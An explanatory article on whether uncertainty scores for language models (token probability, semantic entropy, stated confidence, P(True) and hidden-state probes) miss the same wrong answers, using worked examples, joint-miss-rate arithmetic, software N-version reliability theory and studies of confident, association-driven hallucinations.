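# Do different uncertainty signals in language models miss the same errors?

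## What the four signals measure

A language model generates text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Its wrong answers to factual questions usually read as fluently as its correct ones, so readers cannot identify errors by tone. Researchers have built scores that estimate how likely each answer is to be wrong. Four kinds are in wide use: the probability the model gave to the tokens it produced, the agreement among several answers to the same question, the confidence the model expresses when asked, and the output of a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. A system can use any of these scores to withhold an answer or pass it to a person. It can also combine several, but this adds little if they all miss the same errors.

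*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an error that might do this: "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago." He was born in Honolulu. Obama's name appears very often alongside Chicago in training text, and a model can complete the sentence from that association alone, with as high a probability as it would give to a true statement.

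### How to compute each score

At every step a language model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these numbers, and because each factor below one shrinks the product, long answers score low whatever they contain. The usual remedy is to take logarithms and average over the N tokens of the answer:

mean log-probability = (1/N) · [log P(token 1) + log P(token 2) + … + log P(token N)]

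Each probability here is conditional on the question and the tokens before it. Raising e to this average gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which lies between 0 and 1. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) note in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* that this score is easy to interpret. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) concede in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that dividing by length has some practical success but little theory behind it. A larger weakness is that token probability depends on wording as well as content. A model can spread its probability over "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris", so that each phrasing scores lower than the fact they all express would.

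Farquhar and colleagues use semantic entropy to take the wording out. The procedure samples several answers to one question, with enough randomness that they can differ, and sorts them into groups with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question; another language model makes that judgement. If P(c) is the probability that an answer falls into group c, then

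semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) · log P(c), summed over all groups c

In the full version, P(c) comes from adding up the probabilities of the answers in the group. The discrete version uses the share of samples in the group, so four answers out of ten give 0.4, and it performs about as well. With ten samples, the entropy ranges from 0 when they all mean the same to log 10 (about 2.30 with natural logarithms) when they all differ. The procedure can group answers incorrectly. On a question about the launch of BSkyB's digital service, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different meanings, which made the entropy too high.

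Stated confidence needs no such arithmetic because the model reports it directly. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) used the prompt "Provide your best guess and the probability that it is correct", with a scale from 0.0 to 1.0 and an instruction to add nothing else. They also tried asking for the answer first and the probability in a separate round. In another version, the model chose among phrases from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance", which they converted to numbers using a survey of 123 people. The percentages that models give are mostly between 80 and 100%, and mostly multiples of 5, according to a finding by Xiong and colleagues cited in *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026).

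P(True) also asks the model a question, but its score is a token probability. In the form used by *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), the prompt shows the question and a proposed answer, asks "Is the proposed answer: (A) True (B) False", and ends where the model has to choose a letter. The score is the probability of (A). Researchers classify P(True) differently. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) treats it as a logit-based method, meaning one that uses token probabilities, while *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), by Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, groups it with self-assessment. In one variant, the prompt also lists five sampled answers, which improved the model's judgement on short-answer tasks. That variant is not separate from sampling agreement, because if a model always answers "Chicago",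 the prompt will list "Chicago" five times.

A probe bypasses the output. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and a probe is a small classifier trained on these lists. In the common logistic form it computes

p(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

where h is the hidden state at one chosen layer and token, w holds a weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until p comes out high on questions the model answered correctly and low on the others. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, took 1,000 questions from each dataset, used 70% of them for training, and had a language model judge which answers were right. Their probe reads the last token before the answer begins. It estimates whether the model will get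 the question right, without access to the particular answer that follows.

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained the same kind of classifier to predict whether semantic entropy would be high or low, so training doesn't require known correct answers. But the training labels therefore mark any answer the samples agree on as low-risk, even if it is false.

### The same wrong answer from two models

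As an invented example, suppose we ask two models "In which city was Barack Obama born?" and both answer "Obama was born in Chicago". Of ten answers sampled from the first model, four name Chicago, three Honolulu, two Nairobi and one Los Angeles. All ten sampled from the second model name Chicago, though the wording varies.

To calculate the token probability, we treat each of the five words as one token. In the first model, the first four words have probabilities of 0.90, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99, and "Chicago" has 0.40, matching its four samples out of ten. The mean log-probability is −0.22 and the geometric mean is 0.80. In the second model, "Chicago" has 0.97 and the other probabilities are the same, so the mean log-probability is −0.04 and the geometric mean is 0.96. Averaging in the four easy words raises the first model's score from 0.40 to 0.80, which makes an answer it gives less than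 half the time look fairly safe.

Semantic entropy for the first model is −(0.4 log 0.4 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1), or 1.28. The second model has one group with a share of 1, so its entropy is 0. If w·h + b is −0.4 in the first model and 1.4 in the second, the probe gives 0.40 and 0.80. The remaining values in the example, the self-reports, are assumed to be plausible ones.

| Score | First model (samples scatter) | Second model (samples agree) |
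|---|---|---|
| Token probability, geometric mean | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Semantic entropy | 1.28 | 0 |
| Stated confidence | 80% | 95% |
| P(True) | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Probe, p(correct) | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Entropy strongly indicates that the first model's answer may be wrong, and the probe and P(True) indicate this more weakly. For the second model, every score points towards a correct answer. Some of this agreement is unavoidable, because samples are drawn from the model's token probabilities. If the model gives "Chicago" a probability near 1, its samples will nearly always agree. Samples can also agree in meaning when their wording varies enough to lower the token probability of each. Token probabilities don't constrain the stated confidence, P(True) or the probe's output in the same way. The second model could state 60% confidence, or its hidden state could yield a probe value of 0.30, with all ten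 samples unchanged. Researchers disagree about how often real models behave that way on real errors.

### Access and cost

The choice among these scores often depends on what a model's provider lets the user see. Stated confidence needs only text and one short extra request, or no extra request if the model gives the answer and number together. Token probability requires no work beyond generating the answer, but Bouchard and Chauhan point out that many commercial interfaces do not return it. Tian and colleagues could not get token probabilities, so they estimated P(True) by repeating the question and counting how often the model chose "True".

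Discrete semantic entropy also works on text alone. Kossen and colleagues estimate that it takes five to ten times as much computation as ordinary generation, because it typically requires five to ten answers per question. Comparing those answers takes additional computation. A trained probe adds almost none, because it reuses a hidden state that the model computes anyway. However, it requires questions with labelled answers and access to activations, which in practice means a model with public weights or the cooperation of its developer. What the probe learns from those labels may not carry over to new material. Farquhar and colleagues found that a classifier on hidden states did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions.

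### Ranking answers and setting a threshold

Researchers usually first judge a score by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose seven answers are ranked by semantic entropy as the risk score. The three wrong answers have entropies of 1.28, 0.90 and 0, and the four correct ones have 0.61, 0.33, 0 and 0. This gives twelve pairs of a wrong answer and a correct one. The wrong answers at 1.28 and 0.90 score higher than all four correct answers, which accounts for eight pairs. The wrong answer at 0 scores lower than two correct answers and ties with the other two. Each tie counts as half a pair, so the total is nine and the AUROC is 9/12, or 0.75.

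Published values are of similar size. Farquhar and colleagues tested models from 2023 and measured averages of 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a classifier on hidden states across 30 combinations of task and model. Phillips and colleagues tested four more recent small models on trivia questions from TriviaQA and found averages of 0.83 for semantic entropy, 0.80 for a correctness probe and 0.65 for mean token log-probability. Such rankings do not generalize well. Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 scores on four tasks and three models and found none that was reliable across all of them.

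In selective prediction, a system returns an answer if its risk score is at most a threshold τ and abstains otherwise. A miss is a wrong answer that the system returns. Phillips and colleagues set τ on held-out questions. They fix a tolerable error rate and choose the largest τ that keeps the share of wrong answers among those returned at or below that rate.

With τ at 0.7, the system returns five of the seven answers above, and one of the five is wrong, an error rate of 20%. Lowering τ to 0.5 withholds a correct answer as well, which raises the error rate to 25%. At τ = 0, the error rate is one in three. One wrong answer has zero entropy, so the system can exclude it only by withholding every answer, and you can't tell this from the AUROC of 0.75. Phillips and colleagues found a similar limit in practice when they tested Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, where entropy-based scores could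 not bring the error rate down to 15% while still returning a useful share of answers.

### The intended scope of semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues set out to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed changes them. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for instance, a model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. An error at zero entropy is not arbitrary in this sense, so it falls outside their target. They exclude errors that a model repeats because its training data contained a common misconception, lies in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. They write that the method "does not guarantee factuality".

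Their tests nevertheless counted every wrong answer, whatever its cause, so the average of 0.790 includes errors that the method is not suited to detect. They read the result as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. The method also outperformed the hidden-state classifier, which can in principle detect other errors too. They took this as a sign that a large share of those models' errors were arbitrary.

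*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues) uses the term "self-consistent error" for a wrong answer that a model repeats across its samples. The second model's "Chicago" is an example. When every sample agrees, semantic entropy is zero by definition, so detecting the error requires another signal.

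## How to tell whether two signals miss the same errors

Semantic entropy misses an error like the unanimous "Chicago", so adding a second signal helps only if that signal flags the answer. The joint miss rate measures this over a whole test set. It is the share of wrong answers that neither signal flags at its chosen threshold. Researchers also report correlations and agreement rates, some of which can be computed without knowing which answers are wrong. But these can be the same whether two signals miss the same errors or different ones.

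### Correlation and joint misses

A rank correlation measures how similarly two scores order the same answers. It is 1 if the orders match, near 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. For yes-or-no flags, the phi coefficient measures agreement on the same scale.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, and 100 are wrong. Signals A and B each flag 150 answers, including 60 of the wrong ones, so each misses 40 errors.

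| | B flags | B does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| A flags | 68 answers, 58 wrong | 82 answers, 2 wrong |
| A does not flag | 82 answers, 2 wrong | 768 answers, 38 wrong |

B catches only two of the 40 errors that A misses. The joint miss rate is 38%, whereas independent misses would give 40% × 40%, or 16%. The correlation between the flags over all 1,000 answers understates this overlap. It is a moderate 0.36 because A and B raise most of their false alarms on different correct answers.

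A very different pair of signals can have the same four totals. Suppose A and B both flag 22 of the wrong answers, A alone flags 38, B alone flags 38, and both miss 2. The overall correlation is still 0.36 and each signal still misses 40 errors, but the joint miss rate is 2%.

Leaving out the correct answers removes this problem, but the correlation among wrong answers still depends on how the signals rank errors that both of them flag. For example, signals A and B might rank ten wrong answers, agreeing on the order of the three that look safest and putting the other seven in opposite orders. Their rank correlation would be only 0.32, but if both thresholds accept just those three answers, A and B miss exactly the same errors.

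Agreement rates are also hard to interpret because they depend on how often each method flags a question. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, compared six ways of deciding whether a model knows an answer, including token probability, stated confidence and a classifier on hidden states. They counted how often two methods made the same decision to flag a question as unknown or accept it, whether or not the model's answer was right. For one pair of methods applied to the same model, agreement was 54% on an exam-style dataset and 7% on a commonsense one. They attribute the low agreement between methods to large differences in how often the methods flag questions. If one method flags 95% of questions and another flags 2%, they can agree on at most 7%, even if their scores rank the questions identically. Agreement rates can help someone choose between the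 methods, but they don't show how often two methods miss the same errors.

### The disagreement score

Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, does restrict the comparison to wrong answers. The score, C_H, is the share of wrong answers on which two detectors give different verdicts:

C_H = (errors that only A flags + errors that only B flags) / all errors

A high C_H means that at least one detector catches errors the other misses. A low C_H is ambiguous because the detectors agree whether they both catch an error or both miss it. If A and B each miss 5% of errors, with no overlap, C_H is 0.10 and the joint miss rate is zero. C_H is also 0.10 if they each miss 85% of errors and the joint miss rate is 80%.

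The individual miss rates resolve the ambiguity. If m_A and m_B are the shares of errors that A and B miss, adding them counts every joint miss twice, so

C_H = m_A + m_B − 2 × joint miss rate

joint miss rate = (m_A + m_B − C_H) / 2

Chauhan gives enough detail to calculate C_H for one case, in which Llama-3-8B answered 500 TriviaQA questions and got 205 wrong. One detector measured how little sampled answers contradicted each other, a form of sampling agreement, and the other was P(True). Each detector's threshold maximised the share of wrong answers flagged minus the share of correct answers flagged. Sampling agreement flagged 142 of the errors and P(True) flagged 147. They disagreed on 51 of the 205 errors, which makes C_H 0.249.

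One signal misses 63 of the 205 errors (30.7%), the other misses 58 (28.3%), and both miss the same 35 (17.1%). If the misses were independent, we would expect both signals to miss about 18 errors (8.7%). With only 205 errors, the joint miss rate is a rough estimate (a simple 95% interval runs from about 12% to 22%), but the excess is too large to be explained by chance.

From the same counts, the correlation between the two detectors' flags is 0.53 over all 500 answers and 0.40 among the wrong ones. The overall correlation is higher here partly because each detector tends to flag wrong answers and pass correct ones. That would make their flags correlate over the full set even if their misses were unrelated.

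A joint miss rate should also be reported with a false alarm rate. Flagging an answer whenever either detector flags it would catch 170 of the 205 errors, compared with 147 for P(True) alone, but it would also flag 93 of the 295 correct answers, compared with 64. A stricter threshold might give P(True) alone some of the same gain, so a fair comparison holds the false alarm rate fixed.

### Why separate checks miss the same errors

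Software engineers faced a similar question in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on each input, and a majority vote decides the output. This method can be very reliable if the versions fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why versions are unlikely to fail independently even when the teams have no contact.

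Their argument carries over to checks on a model's answers. Let θ(x) be the probability that a check of some kind misses error x. Suppose two such checks err independently once x is fixed, so the chance that both miss it is θ(x)². Averaging over all errors gives E[θ²]. The variance of θ is by definition E[θ²] − E[θ]², and therefore

P(both miss) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Multiplying the two signals' average miss rates gives E[θ]². The rate at which both signals miss an error is higher than this product by Var(θ). A variance cannot be negative, and this one is zero only if every error is equally hard to catch (leaving aside errors that never occur). Eckhardt and Lee stress that a low failure rate does not imply independence, so the product can be too low even when misses are rare.

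Different values of θ might arise, for example, in a check that samples ten answers and flags the question unless all ten agree in meaning. If the model gives a particular wrong answer in 80% of its samples, all ten match with probability 0.8¹⁰, about 0.1. If it gives the wrong answer 99% of the time, the probability is about 0.9. In this example, 80% of errors are of the first type, which is easier to catch, and 20% are of the second. The check draws new samples each time it runs.

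| Number of checks | Share of errors that all of them miss | Prediction from independence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.17 | 0.068 |
| 3 | 0.8 × 0.1³ + 0.2 × 0.9³ = 0.147 | 0.018 |

The variance in miss rate across errors is 0.102, which is the gap between the share of errors both checks miss (0.17) and the share expected if the checks were independent (0.068). The gap arises because each check leaves a higher proportion of hard errors. Hard errors make up 20% of all errors, 69% of those that one check misses, and 95% of those that two checks miss. The second check therefore misses 65% of the errors that reach it, compared with 26% of all errors. Ten checks, using a hundred samples, would still miss 7% of errors, whereas independence predicts about one in 700,000.

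An error that the model repeats in every possible sample has θ = 1, so no number of batches will catch it. Recomputing token probability for the same answer gives the same number, so for this signal θ is either 0 or 1 for every error. Then E[θ²] equals E[θ], and the second computation catches no new errors.

### The Knight–Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson ran the best-known test of independence, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two American universities write the same program, a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran a million random tests on it and compared its output with a reference program's.

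Six of the versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight versions failed. The reported test statistic (z = 100.51) implies that if the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests.

Copying is unlikely to explain the shared faults, since they involved versions from both universities. Some were subtle mistakes in geometry or arithmetic. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when precision is limited. This fits a θ that varies with the input. The independence model that Knight and Leveson rejected assumes that a version is equally likely to fail on every test, so variation in difficulty is enough to violate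 it, even if no programmer influenced another.

Knight and Leveson did not present their experiment as a case against using several versions, though others sometimes cite it as one. They warned that their result came from one small program and might not extend to others. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that three versions with a majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as one. However, some trios did worse than some single versions.

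The same result appeared forty years later with AI programmers. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to coding agents from several companies and tested the 48 versions that passed the acceptance tests. They counted 429 tests with joint failures, compared with the 115 expected if the versions failed independently. Voting also helped here, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three.

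### Checks that work in different ways

Eckhardt and Lee's model describes repeated draws from one population of versions, or here from one type of check. A probe and a stated confidence are different types, and errors that are hard for one need not be hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs written by deliberately different methods. With a separate function for each method, the result becomes

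P(both miss) = E[θ_A · θ_B] = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the errors that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, and then the pair misses fewer errors than independence predicts. Suppose A has the miss rates used above, 0.1 on 80% of errors and 0.9 on the other 20%, and B has miss rates of 0.3 and 0.1 on the same two groups. Each signal misses 0.26 of all errors, but the fraction that both miss is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.042. Independence would give 0.068, and running A twice would give 0.17.

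In practice, two checks can both miss an error more or less often than independence predicts. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, used data on students who looked for faults in two simulated railway signalling programs, each with eight planted faults. Twenty-seven students read the code and 36 tested how the programs behaved. In one program, 94% of the testers but 15% of the readers missed a certain fault, while 81% of the readers and 28% of the testers missed another. For that program, the calculated rate at which one reader and one tester both miss a fault is 17.9%, below the 21.7% expected if their misses were independent overall. For the other program it is 19.9%, slightly above the expected 19.4%. These joint rates were calculated from the miss rates for each fault, assuming that a reader and a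 tester miss a given fault independently, rather than counted from actual pairs of students.

Even in the program with the positive covariance, a reader and a tester together left fewer faults than two readers (23.5%) or two testers (28.2%). So a second method can help even if it isn't independent of the first, but it has to be good enough on its own. Littlewood and colleagues note that even negative covariance does not guarantee that a mixed pair beats two applications of the better method.

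When two signals each give a fixed verdict on every answer, θ_A and θ_B are 0 or 1, and the covariance is the joint miss rate minus the product of the individual miss rates. In Chauhan's TriviaQA case, it is 17.1% − 8.7%, or 8.4 percentage points. Although P(True) and sampling agreement are different methods, they share more misses on those errors than independent checks would.

### Mixing easy and hard questions

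A positive covariance can come from the choice of test questions. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. The coins are independent under either condition. If chance decides which condition applies to both, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together 26% of the time, not the 25% expected if they were independent overall.

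Pooling datasets can have a much larger effect. Suppose two signals each miss 10% of the errors on a trivia dataset and 50% of those on a biomedical one, and their misses are independent within each dataset. Pooling equal numbers of errors gives each signal a miss rate of 30%, so independence predicts 9% joint misses. The actual figure is 13%, the average of 1% on trivia and 25% on biomedicine. That figure is correct for questions that come in this mixture, but it describes neither dataset, and it is not evidence that the signals share any weakness except that both miss more biomedical errors. Pooling can also inflate correlations over all answers if both risk scores are higher on the harder dataset.

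*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) is about checks that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action. It describes related work that found positive correlations, from 0.30 to 0.75, in all fifteen pairs of checks it could measure. Nearly all of these associations disappeared once the researchers grouped cases by difficulty, and they concluded that they could not tell from their data whether any shared mechanism remained.

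Calculating joint misses separately for each dataset and type of error reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because difficulty still varies within a dataset. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends this separation for checks on AI-written software, with a confidence interval for each class of flaw, because a checker may err independently of the program's author on memory errors but make the same mistakes about access rights. The measure of difficulty also has to come from something other than the signals being compared. If researchers group errors by whether signal A flags them, A gives the same result for every error in a group, so no correlation can appear within it.

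### Selecting errors by one signal's failure

Researchers can select confident errors by keeping only the wrong answers whose samples all agree. Semantic entropy is then zero for every error. In the earlier example with seven answers, its AUROC was 0.75. Keeping only the zero-entropy error lowers the AUROC to 0.25, because that error ties with two of the correct answers and has lower entropy than the other two. If the correct answers are also limited to those whose samples all agree, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5. These low values result from the selection, so they aren't a finding about semantic entropy.

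A signal that wasn't used to select the set can still do well or badly on it, so a drop in its performance there is informative. In Chauhan's counts, P(True) misses 28% of all the errors but 56% of the 63 that sampling agreement misses. Similarly, sampling agreement misses 31% of all the errors but 60% of the 58 that P(True) misses. Comparing the two signals with each other on either set is misleading, because the signal used to select the set misses every error in it by definition, which makes the other signal look far better.

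The same problem can affect a classification of errors. Chauhan sorts errors into four types by whether each of two scores flags them, one based on sampling agreement and the other on token probabilities. Errors on which the scores disagree fall into the two mixed types by definition, so Chauhan does not count that pattern as independent support for the scheme. The main tests use information that did not define the types: verdicts from an LLM judge (a language model that assesses whether the answer is correct) and outside labels, such as how often people look up a question's subject on Wikipedia.

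## The view that all four signals share one blind spot

Token probability, sampling agreement, stated confidence and probes all measure the same model. If the model has learned a false association as firmly as it learns facts, the false answer may look like knowledge on all four. Extra signals would then help detect guesses but not learned errors such as "Obama was born in Chicago". Cheang and colleagues argue in detail that a model's internal states mainly show whether it is recalling something from training, and that it can recall a false association as easily as a true one.

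### From a learned association to a confident error

Their argument builds on an account of factual recall by Geva and colleagues (2023). The model's early layers build a representation of the subject, here "Barack Obama", that encodes many attributes learned in training. In the middle layers, attention (the mechanism that passes information between tokens) carries these attributes to the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts what comes next. The upper layers then extract one attribute as the answer. Nothing in this process checks that the attribute is the right one. If training ties Obama's name closely enough to Chicago, the model can answer "Chicago" when asked where he was born, through the same steps that correctly produce "Chicago" when it is asked where he taught law.

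A strong association puts most of the probability on one name or a few, so the answer's token probability is high and samples mostly agree. Tan and colleagues study the extreme case, self-consistent errors. A probe uses the hidden states produced by this recall, which may closely resemble those that produce a correct answer.

The link to stated confidence is the least tested. When a model reports its confidence, it processes the question again, often together with its own answer, and the same association could lead it to favor that answer again. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the earlier steps. Cheang and colleagues didn't test any method that asks the model for its confidence, and they list this as a limitation. How models compute stated confidence is a separate line of research.

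### Separating associated errors from guesses

To test the account, Cheang and colleagues took 12,293 facts from Wikidata, a public database, about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. They turned each fact into an unfinished sentence, such as "The name of the father of [subject] is". They left out places because a city, a state and a country could all be correct answers, so their data does not include the Chicago example. Two models with public weights, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, completed each sentence with their most probable answer. Llama got 3,506 right and 8,787 wrong.

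They then blocked attention from the subject's tokens, which largely removes the information about whom the sentence concerns, and measured how far the model's output probabilities moved. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the original distribution, Q is the distribution after blocking and M is the average of the two, then

JS(P, Q) = ½ · Σ P · log₂(P/M) + ½ · Σ Q · log₂(Q/M), summed over all possible tokens

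The result is 0 if blocking changes nothing and 1 if P and Q have no tokens in common. A wrong answer counts as an "associated hallucination" if its divergence is above the average for correct answers, and otherwise as an "unassociated hallucination". An example of the second kind is the answer "Portland" for the birthplace of Brenda Johnston, whom the model has learned little about. Llama made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors, and Mistral made 1,284 and 7,655.

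### Overlapping activations

Cheang and colleagues found that the hidden states of associated errors resemble those of correct answers. They compared hidden states at the last token using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two states that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. In Llama's early layers, the similarity was about 0.9 within every group. By layer 25, it had fallen to about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors, but only to about 0.5 among unassociated errors. They attribute this to information about well-known subjects, which pushes each hidden state in its own direction. Without that information, the states stay close together because the prompts share the same wording.

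They also calculated a silhouette coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when two groups form separate clusters. For Llama, it was 0.40 between correct answers and unassociated errors, and 0.002 between correct answers and associated errors. However, two groups that don't form clusters can still differ slightly along some direction that a trained probe can find.

Cheang and colleagues also tested whether Llama could learn to refuse questions it would get wrong. In one version, they fine-tuned it on 1,000 unassociated errors paired with refusals and 1,000 unchanged correct answers. On new questions, the tuned model refused 82% of those that had produced unassociated errors. It also refused 28% of those that had produced associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly, so it did not distinguish associated errors from correct answers. When they trained it on associated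 errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind. Cheang and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the hidden states, which leaves the model no common pattern to learn.

### Detection scores for the two kinds of error

For the main comparison, Cheang and colleagues trained probes on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one kind, then tested them on 200 of each. The probe in the table uses the last token's hidden state in the final layer. The figures for sampling agreement come from a smaller test in the paper's appendix, which used five samples per question.

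| AUROC against correct answers | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Stated confidence | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |

All three signals tested do well on unassociated errors and much worse on associated ones. Two other probes, one on the subject's hidden states and one on attention to the subject, show the same pattern, scoring 0.65 and 0.58 on associated errors for Llama.

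Cheang and colleagues also ranked answers by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page, a measure that does not depend on the answer. On Llama this gave 0.87 for unassociated errors, about the same as token probability, and 0.48 for associated ones. Much of token probability's performance on this dataset could therefore come from distinguishing obscure people from well-known ones.

The three signals fail to different degrees, though. Token probability is no better than guessing at detecting associated errors, while sampling agreement and the probe keep some ability to detect them. Separate AUROCs also don't show whether two signals miss the same associated errors. Measuring that would take a joint miss rate.

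### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

A model might be confidently wrong because it never learned the right answer. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) tried to rule out that explanation in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. They asked models each question from TriviaQA and Natural Questions (a dataset of real search queries) six times, taking the most probable answer once and sampling an answer five times. They treated a model as knowing the answer only if all six attempts matched the reference answer exactly. They then asked the same question with a different introduction, such as a child asking for help with a school project, and kept the cases where the model now got it wrong.

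*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) extended this to a wider range of prompts, some of which included explicit requests for accuracy. Mistral, for example, placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean when asked plainly, but in the Pacific when the prompt included a request for replies "entirely grounded in facts and precision". Across models and prompts, models made this kind of error on about 4% to 14% of the questions they could otherwise answer correctly.

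To check whether the models really knew the answers, the researchers tried steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations to push it towards correct answers. Steering supplies no new facts, so it should help mainly where the model already knows the answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of errors on known questions and 5% to 7% of errors on questions the model had failed all six times. This supports the distinction between the two kinds of error, although most errors of both kinds remained.

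Both papers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated correct answers from errors, using equal numbers of each. In *HACK*, between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions were on the certain side of the threshold, depending on the model, dataset and measure. The same questions tended to produce confident errors under different prompts. For Mistral on Natural Questions, of all the questions that produced errors with high token probability under either of two prompts, on average 41% did so under both, compared with an overlap of 14% for randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size.

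Some of these errors seem to come from a strong association. When asked who published *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*, the instruction-tuned version of Mistral answered "J.K. Rowling" with a probability of 0.99 and a semantic entropy of almost zero. But the 9–43% range is not an estimate of how common errors of association are, because Simhi and colleagues deliberately left out questions on which a model always gives the same wrong answer. The model that names Chicago in all ten samples would qualify only if it answered "Honolulu" when asked plainly.

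The percentages may also include answers that are not errors. In one of six examples in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, a model is asked for the measure of the number of species in an area. It answers "species richness", the standard term, but the reference answer is "biodiversity". In another, a model names Molly Parker as the mother in *Lost in Space*. She played the part in the 2018 series, but the reference answer is June Lockhart, who played it in the original. Simhi and colleagues filtered their data heavily, and a manual check in *HACK* found only one mislabelled answer in forty. However, that check sampled from all errors, and correct answers marked as wrong are probably more common among the confident ones.

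### How far the measures agree on which errors are certain

If the signals share one blind spot, errors that look certain by token probability should also look certain by semantic entropy. Examples like "J.K. Rowling" show that such errors exist. The overlap tables in both papers compare prompts rather than measures, but the published rates put limits on the overlap between measures.

For Mistral on Natural Questions, token probability classifies 39.6% of the errors as certain, while semantic entropy classifies only 20.0% as certain. The two signals can miss at most 20.0% of the errors in common, so semantic entropy catches at least 49% of the errors that token probability misses. On TriviaQA the figures are 17.6% and 11.2%, so it catches at least a third. Part of this difference could come from a stricter threshold for semantic entropy, which would also flag more correct answers.

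For the instruction-trained Mistral, the rates on Natural Questions are 28.7% and 31.2%. Two measures with these rates could miss nearly identical sets of errors or sets with no errors in common. So the 9–43% range shows that each measure misses many errors, but not that they miss the same ones.

### Does the labelling produce the result?

Cheang and colleagues label an error as associated when blocking the subject greatly changes the output. An output can change more if its probability is concentrated on one answer. Suppose blocking the subject leaves ten possible names with a probability of 10% each. If the model originally gave one name 91% and the others 1% each, the divergence is 0.55. If it gave one name 28% and the others 8% each, the divergence is only 0.04. The label therefore tends to select errors with high token probability.

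This selection is partial. A model that answered "John" with 90% probability whoever the subject was would show little change, so the error would count as unassociated. But the selection is strong enough to cast doubt on the AUROC of 0.49 for token probability, because that result is partly built into the test. The value is slightly below 0.5 on both models, with 95% intervals of 0.480–0.495 for Llama and 0.453–0.461 for Mistral, so associated errors had somewhat higher token probabilities than correct answers. The choice of threshold could explain this, because associated errors all have a divergence above the average for correct answers, while the correct answers in the comparison include those below it.

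Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels guarantee a strong effect from blocking attention. In response, they tried two other interventions, corrupting the hidden states of either the subject or the last token at each layer. Both changed the output strongly for correct answers and associated errors, and much less for unassociated errors. They regard this as independent confirmation that the first two groups share a mechanism. The result does show that the similarity extends beyond the attention pathway used for labelling, but they again measured the effect by the Jensen–Shannon divergence of the output, which favoured concentrated outputs.

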